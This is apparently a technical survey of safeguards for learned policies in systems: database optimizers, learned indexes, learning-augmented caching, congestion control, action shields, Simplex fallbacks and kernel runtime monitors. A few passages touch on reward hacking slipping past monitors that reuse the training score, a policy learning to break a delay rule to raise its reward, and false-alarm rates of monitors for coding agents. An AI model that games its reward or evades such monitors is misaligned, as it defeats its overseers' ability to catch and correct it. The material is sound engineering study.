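Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for one set of jobs in November 2021, after pre-production tests. On 70 jobs from a single day, total compute time fell by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%. The largest increase in compute time for any job was 15%, compared with 100% in earlier work that changed rules at random and had no validation. Some of that improvement may be due to QO-Advisor's bandit, which replaced the random choices at the same time. Validation was designed to limit increases in compute time and was less effective at limiting increases in running time. A fifth of the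 jobs took longer than before, and the worst increase was about 45%.

The 14.3% saving applies only to jobs for which the pipeline had found a change, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be about 5% of distinct jobs. If those jobs are of average size, the saving over the whole workload is about 0.7%. That helps explain why Leis and colleagues, citing a 2024 talk by one of QO-Advisor's developers, describe the gains in production as limited and the measurements as noisy and expensive.

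### Trying an index on the live database

Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, runs its trials on customers' own workloads. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues) describes how the service manages indexes automatically. An index is an extra data structure that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. Adding one can make a query faster by orders of magnitude and doesn't change the answer. But a new index also changes which plans the optimizer estimates will take the least work, and the optimizer may switch to a worse plan.

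After making a change, the service measures its effect for 30 minutes to 72 hours, depending on how often the affected queries run. It undoes the change immediately if it detects a regression, according to Microsoft's *Automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance*. It also undoes changes that bring no improvement. Customers who apply a recommendation with a database command don't get this protection.

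*Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work finding that about 11% of the indexes created by Microsoft's service had to be dropped because they slowed queries down. Some customers' queries therefore ran slower for a while. Microsoft can tolerate this because dropping an index undoes the slowdown, and the indexes never caused wrong answers. A trial in production also uses the real data and mix of queries, which a pre-production run can only approximate.

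Wu and colleagues studied such regressions on 14 databases, ten of them from real customers. When they tuned 724 queries one at a time, the recommended indexes cut the total running time by 47% but slowed 46 queries. When they added indexes one by one, the total running time on one customer's database rose by 53%, even though only 14% of its plan changes were regressions.

Most of the serious slowdowns had the same cause as PostgreSQL's trouble with the film queries. The optimizer underestimated the number of rows, so the new index made a loop join look fast. Wu and colleagues built a detector that looks for this pattern and corrects the estimates with row counts from the old plan, which the database has already run. It detected regressions considerably better than existing machine-learning detectors, and it can do so before the new plan runs.

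### Learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

In *Query Optimization in the Wild*, Tian (2025) of Microsoft reports that the industry still hesitates to deploy learned optimizers. The models are expensive to train and run, their choices are hard to explain, and they may cause regressions when workloads change. Most of the learned systems that companies deploy adjust the old optimizer's settings rather than replace it, which Tian calls the "pacemaker approach", as opposed to a "heart transplant". Leis and colleagues add that users rarely notice when a query gets faster but quickly complain when one gets slower, so a few regressions can prevent the deployment of a method that is better on average.

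Researchers are still trying to reduce the regressions. *RELOAD* (2026) extends Balsa, an existing learned optimizer, with methods for retaining and transferring knowledge. In the paper's tests on PostgreSQL, Bao caused up to 2.4 times as many regressions as the improved Balsa.

Databricks, a data-analysis company, avoids risky experiments. Nearly 85% of the joins on its platform are repeats, so *Ultron*, by Nakandala, Korlapati and colleagues, looks up what happened when a join last ran and changes the plan only if the record supports it. The team rejected reinforcement learning because trying out options would make customers' query times unpredictable. In production, Ultron changes about 23% of all joins and has cut the median running time of eligible joins by 25%. In retrospect, the team judged 96% of Ultron's decisions correct.

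Nakandala and colleagues warn that replacing estimated row counts with recorded ones wherever a record exists can mislead an optimizer, even when the records are accurate. The remaining estimates tend to be too low, so the optimizer shifts towards plans for which it has no records. Ultron instead uses the records for specific decisions, such as choosing a join algorithm.

Language models can plan queries offline, but they are too slow to do it as queries arrive, because an optimizer usually has a few hundred milliseconds to choose a join order. Liang and colleagues gave a model up to 15 attempts at each of the 113 film queries. A grammar restricted its output to valid join orders, and a tool ran each one, stopped it if it took longer than the original plan, and returned the running time and row counts. Keeping the best order for each query made the queries 1.29 times as fast on average and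 cut the 90th-percentile running time by 41%. Some of that gain could be luck unless the team timed the winning orders again, because the fastest of 15 noisy runs will look like an improvement even if the orders are equally fast.

The grammar removes the need to check the agent's answers for correctness. Narasayya and Chaudhuri instead let models rewrite the text of the query. This can produce faster versions that changing the join order cannot, but it requires a proof that the new query means the same as the old one.

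## Bounding what a wrong prediction can cost

QO-Advisor can spend hours testing a query plan before anyone relies on it. A database looking up a single record, or a network stack setting its sending rate, has to act too quickly for a trial run. For such decisions, engineers can use the model's prediction untested and design the rest of the system to limit the damage if it is wrong.

### Hints

This approach is older than learned policies. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a hint as a saved computation result that may be wrong, so the system has to check it against information known to be correct before doing anything irreversible. A hint saves time only if it is nearly always right, but the check keeps the system correct even when the hint is wrong.

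The Alto, an early personal computer, kept hints about where each page of a file was on the disk. Every disk page also had a label containing its file's identifier and its page number. The Alto compared the label with the page it wanted before reading or writing, which didn't slow down the transfer. If a hint was wrong, the Alto could rebuild the hints by scanning the whole disk. A bad hint could cause a long wait, but it couldn't make the Alto overwrite the wrong file.

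Saltzer (1996), in *Hints versus caches*, contrasts hints with caches, which must be authoritative and are therefore generally harder to build. A learned policy can serve as a hint wherever its output can be checked quickly. But Lampson warns that systems built on such checks can work correctly and still have severe performance problems, which may appear only under heavy load. Limiting the time lost to wrong predictions therefore takes further work.

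### Searching around a predicted position

Databases usually find records with a B-tree, a tree of sorted keys that leads to a small block of records. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues point out that a B-tree in effect predicts a record's position with a known maximum error, the size of the block. Another kind of model can replace the B-tree if its maximum error is also known.

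Suppose a database holds N records sorted by key, and F(key) is the fraction of records whose keys are no larger than the key being looked up. The record's position is then F(key) × N, so the model only has to learn F. After training, the system runs the model on every stored key and saves its largest overestimate and underestimate.

Suppose a table has 100 million records, and a model's predictions have never been more than 60 positions too high or 40 too low. If the model predicts position 52,400,000 for a key, the record must be between positions 52,399,940 and 52,400,040. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, needs at most 7 comparisons to search those 101 positions, compared with 27 for the whole table. If the model's errors reached 5 million positions in each direction, the search could take 24 comparisons, only 3 fewer than searching the whole table.

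A single model is rarely accurate enough, so Kraska and colleagues used a top-level model to choose among thousands of small ones, each with its own error limits. In their hybrid version, a B-tree replaces any small model whose error exceeds a threshold. If the models can't learn any pattern in the data, nearly the whole index becomes B-trees, so the worst case is about as fast as an ordinary B-tree.

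On 200 million map locations, the learned index found a record in 82 nanoseconds and used 1.5 megabytes, compared with 265 nanoseconds and 13 megabytes for the fastest B-tree. Learned indexes did worse on text keys. On 10 million document identifiers, one took 1,605 nanoseconds, longer than any of the B-trees. Replacing its worst models with B-trees cut that to 1,220 nanoseconds, slightly faster than the best B-tree, but doubled the size of the index. Here the fallback improved typical performance as well as the worst case.

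The error limits apply only to the keys the system tested. If someone inserts 1,000 records near the start of the table, every later record moves 1,000 positions, and the search in the example would miss its target. A search for a key that isn't stored, such as noon when looking for the first record after noon, can also return the wrong position if the model's predictions don't always rise with the key. One remedy is to widen the search whenever the result lies at the edge of the range.

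*Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that learned indexes can beat conventional ones when the data is in memory and doesn't change. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) lists several later designs, including ALEX and the PGM index, that aim to support insertions, give better worst-case guarantees or speed up construction.

An error limit also doesn't limit how long the model takes to run. Kraska and colleagues' first attempt used a general machine-learning library and took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, compared with about 300 for a B-tree on the same data. They got the faster times by generating specialised code for each small model.

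### Consistency and robustness

Researchers have developed a theory of algorithms that use predictions without assuming the predictions are accurate. The theory compares an algorithm's cost with the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future. The worst-case ratio between the two is called consistency when the prediction is exactly right, and robustness when the prediction may be wrong by any amount. Lower values are better for both.

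The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs b, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. Computers face similar choices, such as whether to keep a component powered during an idle period of unknown length or use a fixed amount of energy to shut it down and restart it. Without a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent until the total rent nearly equals the purchase price and then buy, which never costs more than twice the optimum.

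*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first published in 2018) starts with a rule that trusts the prediction completely. The skier buys at once if the predicted season is at least b days and otherwise rents throughout. The rule is optimal when the prediction is correct, so its consistency is 1. But if skis cost 100 times a day's rent (b = 100), a skier who expects 10 days and stays for 10,000 pays 100 times as much as buying at the start would have cost. This ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer.

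Their improved rule has a setting λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the prediction is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ. Rounding aside, the two guarantees follow from a few cases:

- The prediction is long and correct. The skier pays λb in rent and b for the skis, while buying at once would have cost b. The ratio is 1 + λ.
- The prediction is long, but the season ends just after the purchase. The skier has paid λb + b, while renting throughout would have cost λb. The ratio is 1 + 1/λ.
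- The prediction is short and correct. The skier only rents, which is optimal.
- The prediction is short, but the season lasts until day b/λ. The skier has paid b/λ + b, while buying at once would have cost b. The ratio is again 1 + 1/λ.

The consistency is therefore 1 + λ and the robustness is 1 + 1/λ. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, a skier who expects a long season rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, paying 149 in total. This is 1.49 times the optimum if the season is long and 2.98 times if it ends on day 50. A skier who expects a short season buys on day 200 if still skiing, and has then paid 299, when buying on the first day would have cost 100.

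| λ | Buys on day, if the prediction is long | Buys on day, if it is short | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Choosing λ requires an estimate of how accurate the predictions are. If they are exactly right with probability p, the expected ratio is at most p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/λ). This bound is lower than the guarantee of 2 available without predictions when p is greater than 1/(1 + λ). Predictions must therefore be right more than two-thirds of the time to justify λ = 0.5 and about 91% of the time to justify λ = 0.1. This test is cautious because it treats every error as the worst possible. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × OPT), where η is the error in days and OPT is the optimal cost, so small errors do less harm.

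*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as the purchase price grows, no fixed rule can improve one of the two guarantees without worsening the other. Choosing the purchase day at random from a suitable distribution gives a better trade-off on average. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give guarantees of about 1.27 and 2.6.

All these guarantees depend on a known cost model, here the two prices. Zhao and colleagues note that such guarantees usually leave out the overhead of making predictions and retraining the predictor, and the effects of components on one another. A system built from components with good ratios may have no overall guarantee.

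### Mistakes that a cache can notice

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used pages of data. When it is full, it has to evict one page to make room for another. The best page to evict is the one that programs will go longest without needing, so a model can help by predicting when they will next need each page.

Following such predictions blindly can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a cache holds two pages, A and C, and the model keeps wrongly predicting that C will be needed very soon. If programs alternate between requesting B and A, the cache evicts A to load B, then B to load A, missing every time. Evicting C at the start would have caused only one miss.

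*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) limited the damage from wrong predictions by using them inside a classical algorithm that protects recently requested pages. Even with perfect predictions, the method could have twice as many misses as the optimum, because it sometimes protected pages it should have evicted.

*Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss by protecting a page from eviction only after evidence of a mistake. Its method, GUARD, divides time into phases. If a program requests a page that the cache evicted earlier in the same phase, GUARD brings the page back and protects it until the next phase. To make room, it evicts a random page from those that were in the cache when the phase began and have not been requested since. In the example,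 the request for A reveals the mistake, GUARD evicts C, and the misses stop.

Chen and colleagues prove that perfect predictions never trigger this intervention, so the consistency is 1. The robustness is 2Hₖ + 2, where k is the number of pages that fit in the cache and Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For a 100-page cache, the expected number of misses is at most about 12.4 times the optimum. The measured results were much better than this weak bound. On 13 memory traces from standard processor benchmarks, a learned policy called LRB averaged 1.281 times the optimal number of misses, and adding GUARD reduced this to 1.171. The common rule of evicting the least recently used page averaged 1.478.

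GUARD can combine perfect consistency with a finite worst case because a cache makes many small decisions and its errors soon become apparent. A bad eviction causes one miss, which reveals the error when a program requests the page again. The ski-rental rule can't offer both guarantees because the skier makes one large purchase that can't be reversed.

### Scaling a trusted controller

Congestion controllers also make many decisions, but their effects can build up. A sender's congestion window is the amount of data that it may have in transit without acknowledgement. TCP Cubic, a widely used hand-written controller, adjusts the window according to packet losses. Orca, a design from 2020, keeps Cubic for moment-to-moment control and periodically has a neural network correct its window. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the formula:

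window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window, with a between −1 and 1.

Orca's neural network can only scale the window that Cubic suggests, by a factor between one quarter and four. If Cubic suggests 100 packets, Orca must choose a window from 25 to 400 packets. This rules out a window of zero or a million packets, but a connection that stays at a quarter of the right window will waste most of its capacity. Limiting each correction doesn't guarantee good performance over many corrections.

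Yang and colleagues found such failures in tests on emulated networks. In one run, delays were low and Cubic tried to raise the window above 100, but Orca repeatedly pulled it below 50 and the sending rate stayed low. Random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay also reduced Orca's use of the available bandwidth by as much as 18%.

Tighter fixed limits would have prevented some of this, but they would also have blocked some useful corrections, because the right correction depends on the state of the network.

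### Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one

A shield is trusted code that sits between the policy and the system and blocks unsafe actions. Which actions it allows can change with the situation. If the policy picks from a short list, the shield can remove the unsafe options. If the policy outputs numbers, such as fan speeds, the shield can use action projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

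In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed a version that needs only a few arithmetic operations. They first train a model to predict how each part of an action changes a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre. Suppose the temperature is 24°C, the limit is 27°C, and the policy outputs an action that would slow two fans by 1.5 and 1 units. The model predicts a rise of 2°C for each unit the first fan slows and 1°C for each unit the second slows, so the temperature would reach 28°C.

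The shield calculates the smallest correction by dividing the excess by the sum of the squared effects, 1 / (2² + 1²) = 0.2, and multiplying the result by each effect. This takes 0.4 off the first change and 0.2 off the second. The fans slow by 1.1 and 0.8 units, and the predicted temperature is exactly 27°C. The first fan gets the larger correction because it affects the temperature more.

In Dalal and colleagues' simulated tasks, this safeguard kept a learning policy from ever violating its constraints, even early in training. The experiments don't guarantee this in general, because the real temperature stays below the limit only if the learned model is accurate. The simple formula also assumes that an action risks exceeding at most one limit at a time, and that a correction in the last step or so is enough to prevent a violation.

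The last assumption often fails for systems with momentum. When a car is speeding toward a wall, a crash may become unavoidable well before the car hits it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an action as safe only if some later sequence of actions can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. Computing the set of safe actions requires a model that covers everything the system might do. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers often overestimate the range of possible outcomes to be certain of covering it. This makes the safe set smaller than necessary, so the shield also rejects some harmless actions.

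For an operating system or network, someone also has to decide what "safe" means. A temperature limit is easy to write down, but an acceptable sending rate depends on other users' traffic, which the sender can't observe directly.

### Training with certificates

Yang and colleagues' system, C3 (since renamed Canopy), starts from Orca and trains the network to obey stated rules. Under one rule, the window must not grow if recent delays have been high, or shrink if they have been low. Another rule limits how much the window may change in response to small measurement errors.

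During training, a verifier takes a range of delays and calculates bounds that must contain every output the network could produce for them. If the rule allows everything within those bounds, the verifier has a proof, called a certificate, that the network follows the rule for every delay in the range.

The calculated range is often too wide, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network breaks the rule. For example, x − x is always zero, but a verifier given only that x is between 0 and 1, and that treats the two appearances of x separately, gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input into five equal pieces narrows the result to between −0.2 and 0.2. C3 uses five pieces in training because using more, though more precise, would be slower.

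A pass-or-fail score gives the network little to learn from, so C3 rewards partial success. For example, if the window must not grow and the verifier finds that the change could be anywhere from −30 to +10, three-quarters of that range is acceptable, so the network scores 0.75. In the best version, this score makes up a quarter of the total reward and Orca's usual performance measure makes up the rest.

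C3 improved on Orca but didn't come close to a full guarantee. For the rule about high delays, the verifier could certify the network's behaviour at 50–66% of time steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times as often as for Orca. C3's 95th-percentile delays were 7–38% shorter than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% shorter on links with large ones. With 5% measurement noise, bandwidth use fell by at most 2% in the version trained for robustness. However, the rule about delays reduced bandwidth use, which was 7.5% lower than Orca's on real-world mobile traces with large buffers. Doubling the weight of the verifier's score shortened delays by another 32% but reduced bandwidth use by a further 8.2%.

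Each certificate covers one decision and a range of delays, with the other measurements held at their observed values. It can't show that a connection will recover from congestion, because that depends on how the network responds over many steps. Proving such a property would require a model of the network, and Yang and colleagues note that these models generally rest on strong assumptions.

### Safeguards during training

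C3's experiments also show why adding a safeguard only after training can be risky. As Orca trained on its ordinary reward, its performance score rose while its score on the delay rule fell, because training improved its average performance by making it break the rule more.

Walter and colleagues describe how a policy trained without restrictions may come to rely on unsafe actions. If a safeguard blocks those actions after deployment, the policy may do poorly or fail because it never learned an alternative. On three simulated control tasks, they found that policies trained with safeguards performed as well as or better than policies trained without them. Dalal and colleagues report that their safeguard made training converge faster.

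Projection can interfere with learning, though. If the highest safe fan speed is 10, a shield turns requests for 11 and for 100 into the same action with the same reward, so the reward doesn't reflect that 11 was nearly right. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that a request for 100 gets a lower reward than one for 11.

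They also compare two ways of including the shield in training. Engineers can treat it as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or as the last layer of the policy, so that training accounts for the correction directly. Aliasing did more harm in the second approach, but with suitable remedies that approach matched or beat the first on a range of tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated physical systems, and it doesn't show that every safeguard must be present during training. GUARD improved existing cache predictors without retraining them, probably because it intervenes only after a mistake. The case for training with a safeguard is stronger when the safeguard will often override the policy. Verification can also take a lot of computation, and C3's certificates slowed training from 29.6 to 6.2 rounds per second.

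A policy trained behind a shield may still output unsafe actions, because the shield always corrected them during training. Engineers therefore have to keep the shield in place in deployment, and they may need to retrain the policy if they change the shield's limits.

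## Runtime monitors and the return to an older policy

Saxena and colleagues argue that engineers still need to watch the running system even when they can prove something about a learned policy in advance, because the proof relies on an approximate model of that system. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about cars and medical devices. A runtime monitor watches the system, but it also needs something safe to switch to.

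### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a pattern for this called Simplex, which pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct and also have a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program through trusted code that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. The trusted code then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even when the fast program fails.

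Controllers for physical machines are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the command might put the machine in a state that the simple controller couldn't handle. If so, it rejects the command. Otherwise it carries the command out, even if it may be a poor one. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

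In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides summarizing Sha's 2001 article, Foo explains that the switch to the simple controller has to happen before the machine reaches its limit. Suppose a furnace must stay below 900°C and can heat up by another 40°C after the simple controller cuts the fuel. The switch must then happen below 860°C. The states from which the simple controller can safely take over form what Sha calls the recovery region. Engineers can calculate this region from the machine's equations or, where they have no precise model, find it by experiment. Operating systems rarely have such equations, so their developers mostly have to choose switching thresholds by judgement, and they lose the guarantee of a safe takeover.

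Sha's article also gives a reason for keeping the fallback simple. In its model, a program of complexity C, built with effort E, works with probability e^(−C/E), in suitable units. With 10 units of effort, a program of complexity 1 is about 90% reliable. If the team splits the effort between three versions and takes a majority vote, each version is 74% reliable and the vote only 83%. If the team instead spends 9 units on the complex program and 1 on a fallback a tenth as complex, each is about 90% reliable. A system that switches between them correctly fails only if both fail, so it is about 99% reliable. This result assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the switching test is perfect, and Sha concedes that neither is easy to achieve.

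Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, argues that Simplex applies well beyond control systems, as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

### Triggers, rules and actions

Saxena and colleagues want kernel developers to write such safeguards as short specifications called guardrails. Each guardrail has a trigger, a rule and an action. The trigger determines when to check the rule, either at fixed intervals or whenever a particular function runs. The rule is a condition that should hold, such as a delay of at most 20 milliseconds. The action is what the system does if the rule fails. Developers can reduce the overhead by checking a rule less often. The framework is meant to compile each guardrail into a monitor that runs in the kernel.

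The rules cover six kinds of property:

| What the monitor examines | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inputs resemble the training data | Their range and quartiles match |
| Outputs | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Noise barely affects a congestion controller |
| Outputs | Decisions are legal | A memory allocation fits in the available memory |
| Behaviour | Decisions are good enough | A cache policy beats random eviction |
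| Behaviour | The model's gains exceed its overhead | Predictions save more time than they take |
| Behaviour | The system stays fair and keeps making progress | No ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Input checks can give the earliest warning, but an unfamiliar input is weak evidence of a problem because the model may handle it well. A legality check can run before the system acts on an output, while checks on behaviour can run only after the consequences appear.

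The framework can respond to a violation with four actions. "Report" logs the violation for later study. "Replace" switches to a fallback policy. "Retrain" updates the model offline with newer data, and needs protection against malicious programs that trigger it repeatedly. "Deprioritize" lowers the priority of some tasks or kills them, as Linux does when it runs out of memory. Only "replace" and "deprioritize" change the system's behaviour right away.

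Saxena and colleagues suggest that the framework could take the performance measure for a rule from the model's reward function. This would save developers work, but a monitor that uses the same score as training can't catch reward hacking.

### Turning off a disk predictor

The framework's worked example is a modified version of Linux that Hao, Toksoz and colleagues describe in *LinnOS* (2020). Solid-state drives usually complete reads quickly but sometimes stall during internal maintenance. Before each read, a small neural network uses the number of waiting requests and the speed of the last four completed requests to predict whether the read will be fast or slow. If it predicts a slow read, the kernel rejects the request and the application sends it to another drive that holds a copy of the data. A prediction takes 4–6 microseconds, while about half of all reads take more than 200.

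A false revoke, where the kernel refuses a request that would have been fast, delays the request by only about 5–40 microseconds when it is redirected over an Ethernet network. A false submit, where the kernel sends a request to a drive that turns out to be slow, is worse because the kernel can't recall the request. Hao and colleagues therefore trained the neural network to avoid false submits, even though this meant more false revokes.

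Saxena and colleagues' guardrail checks the false-submit rate every second and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5%, which returns the kernel to its default behaviour. In their demonstration, average read time fell after the switch but stayed higher in LinnOS without the guardrail.

LinnOS already had some protection. Every few hours, a program can check whether the boundary between fast and slow reads has moved, and retrain the model if it has moved far enough. LinnOS also uses hedging, which sends a duplicate request to another drive if the first takes too long. If 6% of predictions are false submits, it sends the duplicate once a read has taken longer than 94% of reads normally do. Unlike turning off the model, which helps only later requests, hedging can help a request that is already delayed.

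The 5% threshold may also be too strict for some drives. Hao and colleagues found that housekeeping slowed between 1% and 25% of reads, depending on the drive. If 10% of a drive's reads are normally slow and the model reduces this to 6%, the guardrail turns off a model that was helping. A rule that compared the model with the fallback would avoid this mistake, but the two are hard to compare while only one is making decisions.

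The example rule doesn't turn the model back on. To know when that is safe, the system would have to keep making predictions in the background and compare them with the actual read times. It could then also measure false revokes, which it can't do while it uses the predictions to refuse requests, because those requests never reach the drive.

### Separate checks on data, model and results

Microsoft's SOL, a framework for programs that manage cloud servers, keeps a rejected model running so that it can recover. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) built three such programs. One overclocks processors (runs them faster than their normal speed), another lends out idle processor cores, and the third moves less-used memory to a slower tier.

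SOL runs the model separately from the code that acts on its predictions, so a stalled model can't delay that code. Each prediction has an expiry time, and if no fresh one arrives, the program takes a safe default action, such as returning the processor to normal speed. SOL also checks the incoming data, the model's accuracy and the program's overall effect on the server. If the accuracy check fails, SOL replaces the model's predictions with cautious defaults but keeps training the model.

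Wang and colleagues tested these safeguards on a single server, mostly by causing failures deliberately:

| Problem | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Model always overclocks, though the work is limited by disk speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Model stalls for 30 seconds as the processor goes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| 5% of processor readings are invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
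| Training data understates how many cores customers need | Slowest 1% of requests take up to 40% longer | Well under 10% longer |
| Memory use changes too quickly to learn | Meets its target 66% of the time | 90% of the time |

These results show that the safeguards work against problems their designers anticipated. The memory test also shows why SOL needs more than one check. The check on overall effect corrected brief problems immediately but took several minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate. Wang and colleagues call this check a lagging indicator because it reacts only after performance has suffered. The accuracy check avoided the slow recovery by withholding the bad predictions.

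Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties its checks to a single learned program, so it can't express system-wide properties such as fairness, which may depend on several such programs. Developers also have to write the checking functions. Orca's reliance on Cubic is even narrower because it works only for congestion control.

### Computing both answers

Some systems can also compute the old policy's answer and keep the better one, so they don't need to detect a bad policy. Cummins and colleagues tried this in 2023 with methods that choose compiler passes to make programs smaller. Whenever a method chose something other than the standard -Oz setting, the "-Oz backup" also compiled the function with -Oz and kept whichever version had fewer instructions.

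They applied it to their language model and two older methods: AutoPhase, which uses reinforcement learning, and Coreset-NVP, which tries a few lists of passes that a learned model ranks highly. The percentages are improvements over -Oz across 100,000 functions.

| Method | Alone | With -Oz backup | Compilations added by the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPhase | −3.85% | +1.02% | 100,000 |
| Coreset-NVP | −1.88% | +2.55% | 100,000 |
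| Language model | +3.01% | +3.52% | 5,721 |

AutoPhase saved 6,522 instructions on 1,558 functions but added 32,357 on 8,400 others. The backup finds no new improvements, but it keeps the savings and discards the additions. A policy that is worse than the old one on average can therefore still be useful if it is sometimes better and the system can detect when.

This method is practical when computing both answers has no side effects, comparing them is quick and accurate, and there is time to do both. Code size meets these conditions. The language model took about 100 times as long to choose the passes as the compiler took to run them, so one more compilation added little time. Running time is harder to compare because measurements are noisy. A network sender can't use two sending rates at once on the same connection, so there is no way to measure what the other rate would have achieved.

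Keeping the smaller version doesn't ensure that it's correct, so a system like this still needs tests like those Cummins and colleagues added in 2024.

### How much harm comes before detection

Suppose a policy starts to fail and a monitor that watches its results takes d seconds to detect the failure and switch. If the policy makes r decisions a second, it makes r × d decisions in that time. If each one does an amount of harm h, the total is:

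harm before detection = r × h × d

If only some of the decisions are bad, r counts only those. Suppose a drive handles 10,000 reads a second, and the model wrongly sends 10% of them to a busy drive, adding 2 milliseconds to each. The 1,000 bad decisions made each second add 2 seconds of waiting in total. A monitor that reacts within a second limits the harm to those 2 seconds, spread over 1,000 reads. If nobody detects the problem for three hours, the total is 6 hours of waiting.

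The detection delay includes the time for consequences to appear, for enough evidence to build up, for the next check to run and for the switch itself. In SOL's test with a stalled model, the safeguard cut the time the processor stayed overclocked after going idle from 30 seconds to at most 5. The delay fell by a factor of six and the extra power by a factor of twelve, so harm isn't always proportional to the delay.

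The formula does not limit harm if the monitor never triggers. For example, a policy with a 4.9% false-submit rate stays under the 5% threshold, so its harm can build up indefinitely.

A monitor that checks results also fails when the harm is irreversible. It can react only after at least one bad result, so the harm is at least h, however short the delay. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives deleted files and leaked secrets as examples of irreversible effects in automated software projects. A backup would help with a deleted file but not with a leaked secret. If the system cannot undo the harm, the safeguard must block the decision before it takes effect, as Simplex does with dangerous commands.

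*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that a safeguard can stop only events that the system controls, and can judge them only by what it observes. In the Linux kernel, a monitor can block some events but only observe others. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a language for writing monitors that distinguishes the two kinds of event. Since version 6.0, Linux has had its own system for monitoring kernel behaviour, which responds to a violation by logging it or deliberately crashing the machine.

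### False alarms and conflicting monitors

A monitor that reacts faster usually has less evidence. Suppose a model's true false-submit rate is 3%, below the 5% limit, and its errors are independent. If a monitor measures the rate every second over 100 requests, chance alone will push the measured rate above 5% in about 8% of checks, or about once every 12 seconds. Waiting ten seconds to collect 1,000 requests reduces these false alarms to well under one check in 1,000, but makes the detection delay ten times as long. Real errors often come in clusters, so false alarms may be more common than this calculation suggests.

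To avoid reacting to short dips in activity, SOL's overclocking program stops overclocking only if activity was low for at least 90% of the past 100 seconds. A false alarm slows the system somewhat but does no lasting damage. If false alarms are frequent, though, the old policy runs most of the time and the learned one brings little benefit.

False alarms matter more when real failures are rare. *Tether* (2026) reports that its monitor for coding agents raises false alarms on 2.3–5.0% of harmless runs whose actions the monitor can model. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, there would be about 23 to 50 false alarms for each harmful run. Ray (2026) adds in *What Can Be Enforced?* that recordings of unmonitored agents may not predict a monitor's error rates, because blocking an action changes what the agent tries next.

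Monitors can also trigger each other. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between the two, and they list interference between guardrails as an open problem. For example, one guardrail might lower the priority of a background task because disk reads are slow. The task then waits too long, and a second guardrail restores its priority, which slows the reads again. Engineers can require a minimum time between switches, but this keeps a bad policy running for longer.

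### Fallbacks that have gone stale

A fallback must be ready to take over when needed. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs on time. Saxena and colleagues note that most operating system heuristics use little past data and so can often start making decisions immediately. Linux's watchdog for custom schedulers relies on this when it hands control back to the standard scheduler.

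Some fallbacks depend on recent data. SOL's default predictions therefore have expiry times, after which the program falls back again to a fixed action that needs no data.

A fallback can also become outdated over months or years. A damaged aircraft may respond differently to its controls, so the simple controller may no longer recover from states that were once safe. New hardware or workloads can make an old heuristic's thresholds wrong. Developers may not notice, because the heuristic rarely runs once a learned policy has taken over. They could keep the old policy running on a small share of machines to test it regularly and provide an up-to-date baseline for the learned one.

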